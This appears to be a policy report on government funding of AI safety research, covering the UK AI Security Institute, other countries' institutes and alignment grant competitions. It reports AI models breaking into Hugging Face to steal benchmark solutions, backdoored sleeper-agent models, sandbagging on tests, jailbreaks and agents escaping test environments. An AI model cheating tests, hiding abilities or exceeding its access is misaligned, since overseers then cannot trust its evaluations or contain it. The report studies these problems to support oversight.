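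### Whether nuclear comparisons mislead

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Rebecca Gibbons criticises the habit of comparing AI to nuclear weapons. She finds the comparison useful in one respect, because in both cases a single person can make a decision that harms millions. But American voters elect the president, Congress can remove the president from office, and military officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas the head of an AI company answers to investors.

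Her second objection concerns surety, the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Governments guard their warheads closely, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. Even unreleased models are hard to contain. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had set up their own message board and divided into teams. Gibbons concludes that surety is much easier for nuclear weapons than for AI.

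Supporters of a large project could reply that they want to borrow the Manhattan Project's organisation and urgency, and that it doesn't matter how closely AI resembles a bomb. Hammond could add that his plan answers her first objection by putting the government in charge of the riskiest training. He could answer her second by saying that if AI is harder to contain than a warhead, the government should do more research on containment, in better-protected buildings.

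These replies are fair, but they leave out the models companies have already released, which millions of people use outside any secure building. The government would also start from a weaker position than in 1942, because it would be trying to catch up with companies. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the government began the bomb project, ran all of it, and understood the science.

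Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that people choose historical comparisons whose endings reassure them. Apollo and the Manhattan Project are famous because they achieved their goals. President Nixon's "war on cancer" of 1971 is at least as good a comparison for AI safety. More than 50 years later, researchers have found many better treatments, but no one can say when the war will be over.

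### Why "solve alignment" is hard to check

To solve alignment, a project would have to show that its methods work on systems more capable than any that exist, and in situations nobody has thought of. Kennedy could set a deadline for the Moon landing because his engineers had some idea of how much work was left, but scientists disagree about how difficult alignment is. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible".

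She would give each promising line of research its own team, because nobody knows which will succeed. Groves and the leaders of Operation Warp Speed also backed several approaches at once, but they had a way to find out which ones worked.

A project could replace the vague goal with a number, but the number might measure the wrong thing. Hammond describes an experiment in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation of what each neuron, or small processing unit, does in an older model, GPT-2. About 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons received an explanation that accounted for at least 80% of their behaviour:

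1,000 ÷ 307,200 = 0.3%

A government could set a target of explaining 50% of a model's neurons, and anyone could check whether researchers had reached it. But researchers could reach it by explaining the easy half and still know little about why the model behaves as it does. OpenAI found that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that the interesting ones tended to have several unrelated functions, which makes them hard to explain.

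### Why passing a safety test may not show that a system is safe

Suppose testers give an AI system *n* tasks chosen at random from the work it will really do, and it causes no harm in any of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

When a system passes all *n* of its tests, statisticians often set the upper limit on its failure rate, *p*, at the rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing no failures. That limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.03%, or up to 3,000 failures a day if customers gave the system 10 million tasks a day. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take 3 million clean tests.

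That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the tests resemble real use. Testers can't include situations they haven't imagined, and an agent that runs for days may meet many of them. COVID-19 vaccines had the same problem on a smaller scale. They did very well in the 2020 trials but were much less effective at preventing infection with later variants.

A system may also pass a test by cheating. While OpenAI was scoring its models on a set of hacking problems, the models broke into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models had concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. A high score obtained with stolen solutions would not have measured how well the models could solve the problems themselves.

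The hardest case is a system that behaves differently when it is under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. The cars passed, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic produced similar behaviour in language models by training them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have thought the models safe.

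Hubinger and colleagues planted that behaviour, so their experiment does not show how often it arises by itself. But models do sometimes misjudge whether a situation is real, as Anthropic's may have done in the July incidents. The same model can therefore behave well in a test and badly outside it, and testers do not fully control how the model interprets the situation.

Tests are still worth running, because a failed test reveals a real problem and a passed one rules out the failures it could detect. Researchers can also inspect the model's internal states or add safeguards that limit the damage if a test was wrong. A regulator would then judge the whole argument for the model's safety, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for her government project. This is a sensible way to make decisions, but it does not produce a single moment of success like a Moon landing.

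### Narrower targets

Some parts of AI safety could have a finishing line, provided that outsiders can set up a test to which they already know the answer:

| Target | A possible check | What success would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A secure enclosure for testing agents | Hackers and AI agents spend six months trying to break out | How the agents behave outside it |
| Protection of model weights from foreign governments | American intelligence agencies try to steal a dummy model | Harm from the model's lawful users, or from the model itself |
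| A method for finding hidden goals | One team plants goals in some models and another team looks for them | Whether goals that arise naturally are equally easy to find |
| Tools to verify limits on AI development | Organisers hide forbidden training runs for inspectors to find | Whether the limits are strict enough |

The last of these has the most political support. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for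 a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both companies welcomed the idea of being able to slow down.

Fortune (2026) linked the letter to ways of verifying that a slowdown is happening, although the letter does not mention verification. The link makes sense, because the letter says competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and each would want proof that the others were slowing down too. But the signatories disagree about what they want. The Decoder reports that one of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks a deliberate slowdown would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one.

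People can support research on verification without supporting a slowdown in AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm. They still want the government to speed up work on verification, because countries that distrust each other could not make an agreement without it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests building the controls into AI chips as one technical route.

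The effort to detect nuclear tests is a good precedent. In 1959 the Pentagon's research agency started Project Vela to find ways of detecting nuclear explosions underground, in the atmosphere and in space. It paid for more than 100 standard earthquake-monitoring stations around the world. Scientists could check their methods against American tests whose time, place and size they knew. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all but underground nuclear tests, which they left out partly because they could not agree on how to verify a ban. The research continued, and a later treaty limited the size of underground tests.

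A project on AI verification could work in a similar way. The government might rent several data centres and secretly run forbidden training jobs in some of them. Inspectors would have to identify those centres without seeing the companies' code or customers' data. A reasonable target might be to catch 95 out of 100 forbidden runs while wrongly accusing no more than one innocent centre in 100. One agency could lead the work. Engineers can already measure a data centre's electricity use and count its chips, but they would need more research to tell training apart from serving customers without exposing commercial secrets.

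The tools would also have to match the limits governments chose. Computing power is the easiest to count, but as Hammond notes, better training methods can produce the same capabilities with less of it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing by when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would have to measure capability, and a model might deliberately do badly on the test, or its owner might make it do so. Limits on automated AI research could be even harder to verify, because a company could spread the work over many small experiments.

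Another weakness is that the tools' intended users have no international agreement to enforce. Project Vela also began before the treaties, so this is no reason to wait, but governments would have to pay for the work without knowing whether they would ever use it.

Verified limits would not by themselves make any AI system safe. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing AI development so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. A verification project could help create time for that work, but governments and companies would still have to fund alignment research, most of which has no definite endpoint.

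## Government institutes that do safety research themselves

A government can employ safety researchers permanently, which suits work with no fixed end. The leading example is the UK AI Security Institute. According to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026; the headline should say pounds, not euros), it is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models.

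### How Britain built its institute

The institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million. Its first chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to the prime minister as well as the technology secretary. In September, he wrote that his department had employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. In November 2023, the month of the first international AI safety summit, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. It took its present name in February 2025.

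The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Its researchers are therefore civil servants, and a minister answers for their work. The government could start within weeks because a minister can set up a directorate without asking Parliament for a law, but a minister can also close or redirect one in the same way. Being part of a department also makes it easier for the researchers to work with the intelligence agencies on subjects such as biological weapons.

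In June 2025 the government promised the institute £240 million, but the yearly figures that DSIT (2025) published in October amount to a small cut. The institute had £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and was due to receive £60 million in each of the following four years. DSIT intended this money to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, which is 16% less than the institute had that year. DSIT also reserved the right to move money between its programmes, so these sums could change.

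Britain still spends far more on its institute than other countries do on theirs. Its £60 million is about $80 million at October 2026 exchange rates, eight times the most that Congress allowed CAISI, the American testing centre, for 2026.

By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, many of whom came from AI companies and universities. They would have been very hard to hire on civil service pay scales, so the institute adds an allowance for technical skills. A 2025 advertisement for its most senior technical grade offered £145,000 a year, made up of £68,770 in ordinary civil service pay and a £76,230 allowance. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. The pay rules are probably a bigger obstacle to matching those salaries than the budget, since paying 100 researchers £145,000 each would take £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the institute's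 money for 2025/26.

### From a test to a published finding

The institute has teams studying hacking, chemical and biological weapons, crime, persuasion, and the safeguards companies put on their models. Other teams study alignment, AI control, and how well society could withstand harm from AI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in several ways, and when the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm.

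Experts who get past a model's safeguards report the weakness to the developer in confidence, and may try again after the developer has made changes. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had received more than a dozen such reports from the institute about its protections against biological misuse, and that it had changed its software and retrained some of its filters in response. The institute cannot order such changes or stop a company from releasing a model.

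The public usually learns about this work from the safety report a company publishes with its model, so the company has a lot of control over what appears. The institute also publishes its own results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round a model's safeguards on many different requests, for every system they examined. But jailbreaks were becoming harder to find, and the time an expert needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The institute did not name the two models, which probably helps it keep companies' cooperation but prevents customers from choosing the safer one.

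Some of its projects go well beyond testing. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political questions with 19 language models. Further training to make a model persuasive increased its effect on people's opinions by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Companies have little reason to do research like this, because it could embarrass them.

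In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues at the institute studied whether testers can tell when a model is deliberately doing badly. One team trained some models to hide their abilities and left others honest, and a second team could not reliably tell them apart. Training a model on a single correct answer did bring back hidden abilities, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This negative result is useful to anyone who plans to enforce a limit on AI capabilities by testing.

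The institute also works on scalable oversight, the subject of the team that OpenAI disbanded in 2024. One of its approaches is debate, which its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, helped to invent at OpenAI in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who could not have answered it alone decides which is right. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In 2025 Irving and several colleagues set out what researchers would have to prove before anyone could rely on debate to show that a system is safe. Several of the steps are unsolved problems in mathematics or machine learning, so this is slow work that a state institute can continue after companies lose interest.

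Although the institute is publicly owned, it needs secure enclosures for its experiments as much as the companies do. One of the incidents of August 2026 came from its own testing.

### The national laboratory that Blair and Hague proposed

Britain could have built a different kind of institute. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) called for a national laboratory named Sentinel to research and test safe AI. Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, published the proposal through Blair's policy institute two months after the taskforce began. They wanted Sentinel to become the "brain" of an AI regulator in Britain and eventually of an international one.

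They argued that nobody yet knows how to regulate AI effectively, and that finding out will remain a research problem. If a regulator only enforced a fixed list of rules, those rules would soon be wrong. If researchers worked closely with the regulator, it could revise its tests as models changed, and the researchers would know which questions it needed answered.

Blair and Hague also doubted that Britain's existing institutions could do the job. They pointed out that the latest strategy of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, hardly mentioned large language models, and that most of the expertise was in companies. They considered the £100 million for the taskforce and £900 million for a supercomputer a step in the right direction, but too little.

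The government adopted about half of this idea. The AI Security Institute does both research and testing, and it hired people from the companies, as Blair and Hague had recommended. But Britain has no AI regulator for it to advise. When its experts find a serious fault, they have to persuade the developer to fix it, whereas a regulator advised by Sentinel could have required the fix.

Keeping the research institute separate from the regulator has some advantages. A company may show more to researchers who cannot fine it, and researchers who work for a regulator could end up spending their time on individual cases. A regulator that uses its own laboratory's tests also has a reason to defend them when outsiders find flaws. Still, the incidents of 2026 make voluntary cooperation look unreliable. A reasonable compromise would be a separate regulator with a legal duty to consult the institute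 and the power to act on its findings.

### The October 2026 budget

The British government announced the institute's extra £120 million on 24 October 2026, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Budget on 28 October included the same sum, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). AFP reports that two days before the announcement, governments and companies took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language.

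HM Treasury gave no period for the £120 million, although it did say that £23 million for a new AI Economics Institute would last three years. The length makes a great difference. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, the money would raise the institute's budget like this:

£60 million + (£120 million ÷ 3) = £100 million a year

That would be an increase of two-thirds. If the institute had to spend it all in 2027/28, its budget would triple to £180 million and then fall back to £60 million. It could hardly offer permanent jobs on that basis, so it would probably have to spend much of the money on computing power or outside contracts.

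The government also promised £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, again without saying over what period. The money is part of a £165 million initiative, and the other £65 million will go to better disease monitoring and to medicines and vaccines for the most worrying pathogens. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, according to the government's description in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute credits for using their models, and the government hopes philanthropists will add money later.

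The laboratory's first tasks will be to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. This could limit the damage if somebody used AI to design a pathogen, so it counts as research on misuse. But the work would be worth doing even if AI had never made biological weapons easier to build, and it will not help anyone understand why a model fails to follow its instructions. Anyone adding up British spending on AI safety should list the £100 million separately.

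techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the trade association for British technology companies, puts the whole AI security package at more than £415 million, but the institute's share is only 29%. Most of the rest will pay for using AI to fight disease and defend against hackers. techUK had asked the government to give the institute more money, which suggests that the companies the institute tests do not find it much of a burden.

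Professional Security also reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Researchers badly lack a reliable record of how agents fail outside planned tests. The unit's investigators could supply one, depending on whether companies have to report incidents and whether the unit can share what it learns.

Reid sees in these announcements a strategy of creating institutions outside existing departments. The Biosecurity Lab fits that description, but the AI Security Institute is still part of DSIT.

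### Institutes in other countries

According to The Star, the British institute is becoming a model for other governments. Most have spent much less, and several have given the name "institute" to a network or to a centre that already existed. The sums below are not strictly comparable, because they cover different periods and some pay for more than safety research:

| | Where the institute sits | Public money announced |
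|---|---|---|
| Canada | A ministry, with research run by two outside bodies | C$50 million over five years |
| Australia | The industry department | A$29.9 million |
| Singapore | A university research centre | S$50 million for the centre, founded in 2022 |
| India | A network of universities and other partners | About ₹205 million for "safe and trusted AI" in the national AI programme |
| European Union | The European Commission | About €9 million for outside help with testing, on top of the office's own staff |

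Canada's C$10 million a year is less than a tenth of the British institute's budget. The Canadian government sends much of the research money through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that gives grants to academics. Canada therefore doesn't have to compete with companies to hire a large staff, but it has few people who can test a new model at short notice.

India's figure is only 0.2% of its national AI programme's budget of about ₹104 billion. The genome project set aside a share at least 15 times as large. Singapore chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute in 2024. The centre already had researchers and money, but its S$50 million was also meant for work on privacy and other kinds of trustworthy technology.

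Japan placed its institute in an agency that promotes information technology, and several ministries contribute to its work. In 2024 the institute published guides to evaluating AI systems and to attacking them to find weaknesses. Companies can use these guides, though the guides mostly organise existing knowledge. South Korea put its institute inside a large state laboratory for electronics and telecommunications. The institute therefore has experienced engineers nearby, but its planned staff of about 30 cannot cover all the subjects the British institute does.

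Like Sentinel, the European Union's AI Office belongs to a regulator. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can demand information from companies or access to a model to evaluate it. Britain's government researchers have no such legal powers. However, the AI Office has few researchers of its own, buys much of its technical help from contractors, and has published little original research.

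China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network started in February 2025, as its counterpart to these institutes. The association brings together universities, state research bodies and laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. It mainly represents China abroad, and its members do the research under their own budgets. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the most productive members, published tests of Chinese and American models in July 2025, covering seven dangers that included hacking, deception and self-replication. It judged that no model had crossed its most serious threshold, but that several had reached the level at which it recommends stronger safeguards.

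China's main public funder of basic science has also offered grants for research on aligning large models with human values. No reliable total exists for Chinese state spending on the subject. A list of institutes would miss much of it, because the money goes through universities and laboratories that also work on many other things.

Small institutes have done some of their best work together. In 2025 Singapore led a joint test of language models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A company whose engineers work mostly in English could easily overlook this, and an institute can find speakers of other languages without a budget of £60 million a year. For a small country, specialising in this way makes more sense than building a smaller version of the British institute.

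### An assessment of 24 countries

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*) led a systematic assessment of how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI. The assessment, which the World Internet Conference published in November, found relatively stable arrangements for safety research in 11 of the countries.

The assessment used 22 indicators in six groups. Most of the countries did fairly well on institutions and organisation, but worse on technical safety, accountability, and checking whether companies keep their promises. Fewer than 30% of the countries, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Research is therefore more common than the incident reporting that researchers could use to learn what had gone wrong.

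The 11 countries are best understood as those with lasting arrangements for research, which are not necessarily large or productive. A government could run a modest grant scheme for years without learning anything important, and a new institute might do excellent work even though its future is uncertain.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh used only public information, up to 31 August 2026, which favours governments that publish a lot. A country whose intelligence service tested models in secret would get no credit for it, and an administration that stopped its institute from publishing would look less prepared even if the testing continued. The cut-off excludes the British budget of October. They did not cover military uses of AI, and they warn readers against treating the results as a ranking.

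Among the authors, Zeng Yi works at Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at the University of Cambridge. Everyone in the writing group came from a Chinese university, Zeng's institute or the conference, a Beijing-based international organisation that grew out of a Chinese government event. The wider list of contributors includes Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and European groups such as SaferAI and the British Standards Institution.

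Zeng was therefore helping to judge a field in which his own institute is one of China's main public bodies. Because of this, the individual scores for China and its rivals need checking against the public documents behind them. His involvement is not a reason to dismiss the findings, which are mostly unflattering to governments in general.

### What the change of name altered

In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He promised in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change". But the same announcement gave it a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The announcement also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

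Dropping bias from the remit was a real loss. When the government founded the institute in 2023, it promised to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Work on loss of control continued after the renaming. The first grant scheme after it covered the oversight and control of AI systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, and the institute expanded its own alignment research that year. The persuasion study came out ten months after the renaming, although a minister could have decided that political argument was too close to freedom of speech.

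Britain announced the new name days after a summit in Paris where it and the United States had both declined to sign the joint declaration on AI. Ministers may have wanted a name the new American administration would like better. The institute dropped "safety" from its name and gave up research on bias, but kept most of its other work. The American centre dropped "safety" from its name four months later, and in 2026 it lost its director and its right to publish assessments. An institute's name is evidently a poor guide to its condition, and it is more useful to know who chooses its director and whether it can publish bad news.

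### Whether a law would protect an institute

The British institute has survived several political changes without any law of its own. A Conservative government created it, a Labour government kept it after winning the 2024 election, and a new chancellor, John Healey, increased its funding in 2026. One reason may be that the idea had supporters in both main parties from the start, as the proposal by Blair and Hague suggests. But this record covers only three and a half years, and no British government hostile to the idea has yet come to power.

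In November 2024 Kyle said he intended to make the institute a body at arm's length from ministers. Two years later it was still a directorate. A law could make the institute harder to close, but experience elsewhere suggests this would not be enough to protect it.

An institute evidently depends more on its yearly budget than on its founding law. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 to advise it on science. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office and it closed, although Congress never repealed the law. By contrast, funding for American nanotechnology continued for years after its authorisations had run out.

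South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute but does not require the minister to do so.

The act that set up ARIA, the British agency for speculative research, gives it firmer protection, because ministers cannot dissolve the agency in its first ten years without a new law. According to DSIT, ARIA's budget is due to rise from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, while the institute's original funding settlement was flat. The law probably did not cause the increase, but it lets ARIA recruit people for projects that will take years.

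A similar act for the AI Security Institute could protect what the American centre lost. For instance, it could give the director a fixed term and let the institute publish its findings without a minister's approval, except for dangerous details and companies' secrets. Parliament would still vote on the institute's money each year, so ministers could underfund it, though they would have to do so publicly.

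This legal protection has drawbacks. Laws take time to change, and AI has changed a great deal since 2023. An act passed that year might have listed research subjects suited to chatbots and omitted agents that break out of their test environments. Ministers could also write a narrow remit into the act, which would take another act to widen. It would be safer to define the institute's purpose broadly and let its researchers choose the subjects.

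## Open competitions for research grants

A state institute can study only what its own staff have the time and skills for. A government can also publish the questions it cares about and let outside researchers compete for grants to work on them. The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads, is one of the largest such competitions in AI safety.

The UK's AI Security Institute launched its AI alignment project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and foundations. The backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud-computing business, which offered up to £5 million of computing time, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The White House had called for similar funding a week earlier but did not provide a budget,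 according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

### What the institute asked for

The UK AI Security Institute sorted its research questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental, so that an economist or a mathematician could go straight to the relevant part. It gave some subjects much more detail than others. Many of the questions concerned scalable oversight and debate because, the institute said, its staff and their collaborators had worked on those subjects so far. It asked applicants not to read the detail as a ranking and accepted ideas from outside the list, but applicants tend to propose work that a funder has already described.

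Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply to the Alignment Project, and UK AISI offered to find a host organisation for people working alone. Grants normally ran from £50,000 to £1 million and covered all eligible costs, including salaries. Instead of a grant, companies might get investment in return for shares. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out two rules that matter for a field short of people. The lead applicant needed an employment contract, which excluded most doctoral students from that role, though they could work on a project that someone else led. Teams could not spend the money on training, because the institute expected them to have the necessary skills already.

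The institute pays monthly in arrears, after a team has reported on its milestones. A university can easily pay a researcher's salary for a month and claim it back, but a two-person non-profit may not have the cash. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. If a team can't finish and has no good reason, the funders may end the grant or ask for some of the money back.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

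Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, due on 10 September 2025. UK AISI's *How to apply* required each proposal to be relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to lead to something usable, and to come from a team that could deliver it. The institute planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. More than 800 applications arrived, so keeping to that timetable would have meant assessing about 160 every working day.

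Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to work with a "research sponsor", an institute expert who helped improve the plan and the budget. The sponsors took no part in the final decision because they might have favoured proposals they had helped to write. A separate panel assessed the full applications.

A two-stage application process saves applicants a great deal of time. *On the Time Spent Preparing Grant Proposals* (Herbert et al., 2013), a survey of Australian medical researchers, found that a new proposal took an average of 38 working days. At that rate, full applications from the roughly 700 teams that the institute rejected at the first stage would have taken about 120 years of work. But the rejected teams got no individual feedback, so the newcomers among them learned little about what they had done wrong.

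On 20 February 2026 the institute announced the results in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its assessors had shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60 of them. New partners had meanwhile raised the total to £27 million, which gives:

60 ÷ 800 = 7.5% of applications funded

£27 million ÷ 60 = £450,000 per project

Both results are approximate. The success rate was slightly below 7.5%, because there were more than 800 applications, and the £27 million may include computing credits as well as cash. Of the shortlisted teams, 59% won a grant, so most rejections came at the quick first reading.

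The fund could probably have used more money. On 27 November 2025 Irving (2025), then the institute's chief scientist, appealed to donors on social media. He wrote that about 100 proposals looked very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. It then raised £12 million, nearly the lower figure, but supported only 60 projects. Perhaps the budgets grew as applicants worked out their plans, or the final panel was stricter than Irving.

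OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the total. It said the money would not affect which projects were chosen, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. However, the institute lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, so company donations remain a possible conflict of interest.

The 60 projects include work that AI companies are unlikely to do themselves:

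- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to pursue as few aims of its own as possible.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One of their subjects is what an AI system should remember, since its designers, unlike a human worker's employer, can make it forget.
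- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training. With present optimisers, nobody can predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. Theirs should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer solutions.

The competition attracted people from outside AI safety, including the well-known economists Bergemann and Morris. Applications came from 42 countries, but the winners came from only eight, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

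### What happened to AI during the wait

The awards were announced publicly in February, 205 days after the call opened and 163 days after the first deadline. The institute had planned to tell applicants by 19 November, three months earlier, so some winners may have heard privately before the announcement.

AI systems improved a good deal in that time. One common yardstick is the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take skilled people. METR estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, counting tasks that a model completes half the time. The AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about 128 days, for tasks completed 80% of the time, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Over 205 days these rates imply growth of:

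2^(205 ÷ 89) = 4.9 times

2^(205 ÷ 128) = 3.0 times

Between the call and the awards, the tasks that agents could do became three to five times as long. If the institute had met its own deadline, their length would have roughly doubled between the two.

The wait matters less for a theorem about incentives, which will still be true a year later, than for an experiment on a particular model's weaknesses, which may be out of date before it starts. The length of the project is a bigger problem than the wait. The fund recommended six months to two years for most projects, and at the slower of the two rates, task lengths would grow another sevenfold during a one-year project. A funder could respond by letting teams switch to newer models without renegotiating their milestones.

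The institute had already tried a quicker method. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered up to £200,000 for work on subjects such as hacking and the misuse of AI. Researchers could apply at any time, and the institute aimed to decide within about ten weeks of the first application. According to UK AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, more than 100 applications arrived in three months, and the institute changed the process again after some applicants asked for it to be clearer and faster. Without a common deadline, nobody has to wait for a call to close, but assessors see proposals one at a time and may fund an adequate one that they would have rejected if they had seen the better ones that came later.

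### The second round that did not open

When the institute announced the first awards in February 2026, it promised to open another round that summer. Its list of research priorities still included this promise in March. By 13 August, it had changed the project's main page to say that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant schemes (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*). It gave no reason and did not name a replacement. AFP's report of the extra £120 million for the institute in October does not mention any new grants.

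One possible reason is that the people who ran the competition left. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that by mid-June researchers from the institute's alignment team had joined a smaller research group, Timaeus, to start a non-profit called Sequent. Sequent has since become Resolution, where Irving leads research. Two more of the institute's alignment researchers are among the founders, and others from the team have followed. The alignment team had run the fund and advised its applicants, so losing them would have made another round hard to staff. The institute may also have lacked the money for another round, since the first used the whole £27 million and the institute's own budget was flat until October. The timing is consistent with both reasons, but the institute has not confirmed either.

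The founders of Resolution believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years. They argue that if separate organisations share ideas only every six months, the field will have time for very few exchanges before then, so they want theorists and engineers to work together in one organisation. This is an argument against relying on scattered grants, although the founders had just awarded 60 grants themselves, and they made it as part of an appeal for funding. Resolution still wants to collaborate with other groups.

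Cancelling a round harms researchers beyond the loss of that year's grants. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a later round, and some probably did. A researcher considering a move into alignment also needs to know who might pay for the next project. Britain's quantum programme funded its researchers in five-year phases, while the Alignment Project's first winners could not count on a second call.

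### Other British and Canadian grants

Before this competition, Britain had run a smaller one called the Systemic AI Safety Grants, for research on AI's effects on society. The government announced £8.5 million for the grants in May 2024 and put £4 million into a first phase, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. More than 300 teams applied for 20 grants of up to £200,000, a success rate of under 7%. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice (UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*).

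The 20 small grants covered a wide range of subjects, and most subjects got a single team for about a year. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is studying how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them, a subject that looks well chosen after the summer of 2026. A team at Oxford is working on the safety of agents that operate a computer directly. Others are studying AI in courts, telephone networks and wearable devices.

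Canada joined the British competition for alignment research instead of holding its own. Its research funder CIFAR contributed to the Alignment Project, which chose four Canadian researchers. CIFAR's programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute funds two projects at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, as part of the Alignment Project (Amii (2026)). This saves money for a country with a small AI safety budget, because the British organised the reviewing. But Canada depends on a British timetable and agenda, and it too was left without a second round.

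In June 2026 the British government announced a much larger sum, up to £60 million over six years, for two new university laboratories in fundamental AI research. The earlier plan was £40 million for one laboratory (DSIT, *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*). University College London leads one, which will develop open-source AI that runs on ordinary hardware. Oxford leads the other, which will look for ways to make AI learn more efficiently.

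| | Alignment Project | Systemic AI Safety Grants, first phase | Fundamental AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £27 million | £4 million | Up to £60 million |
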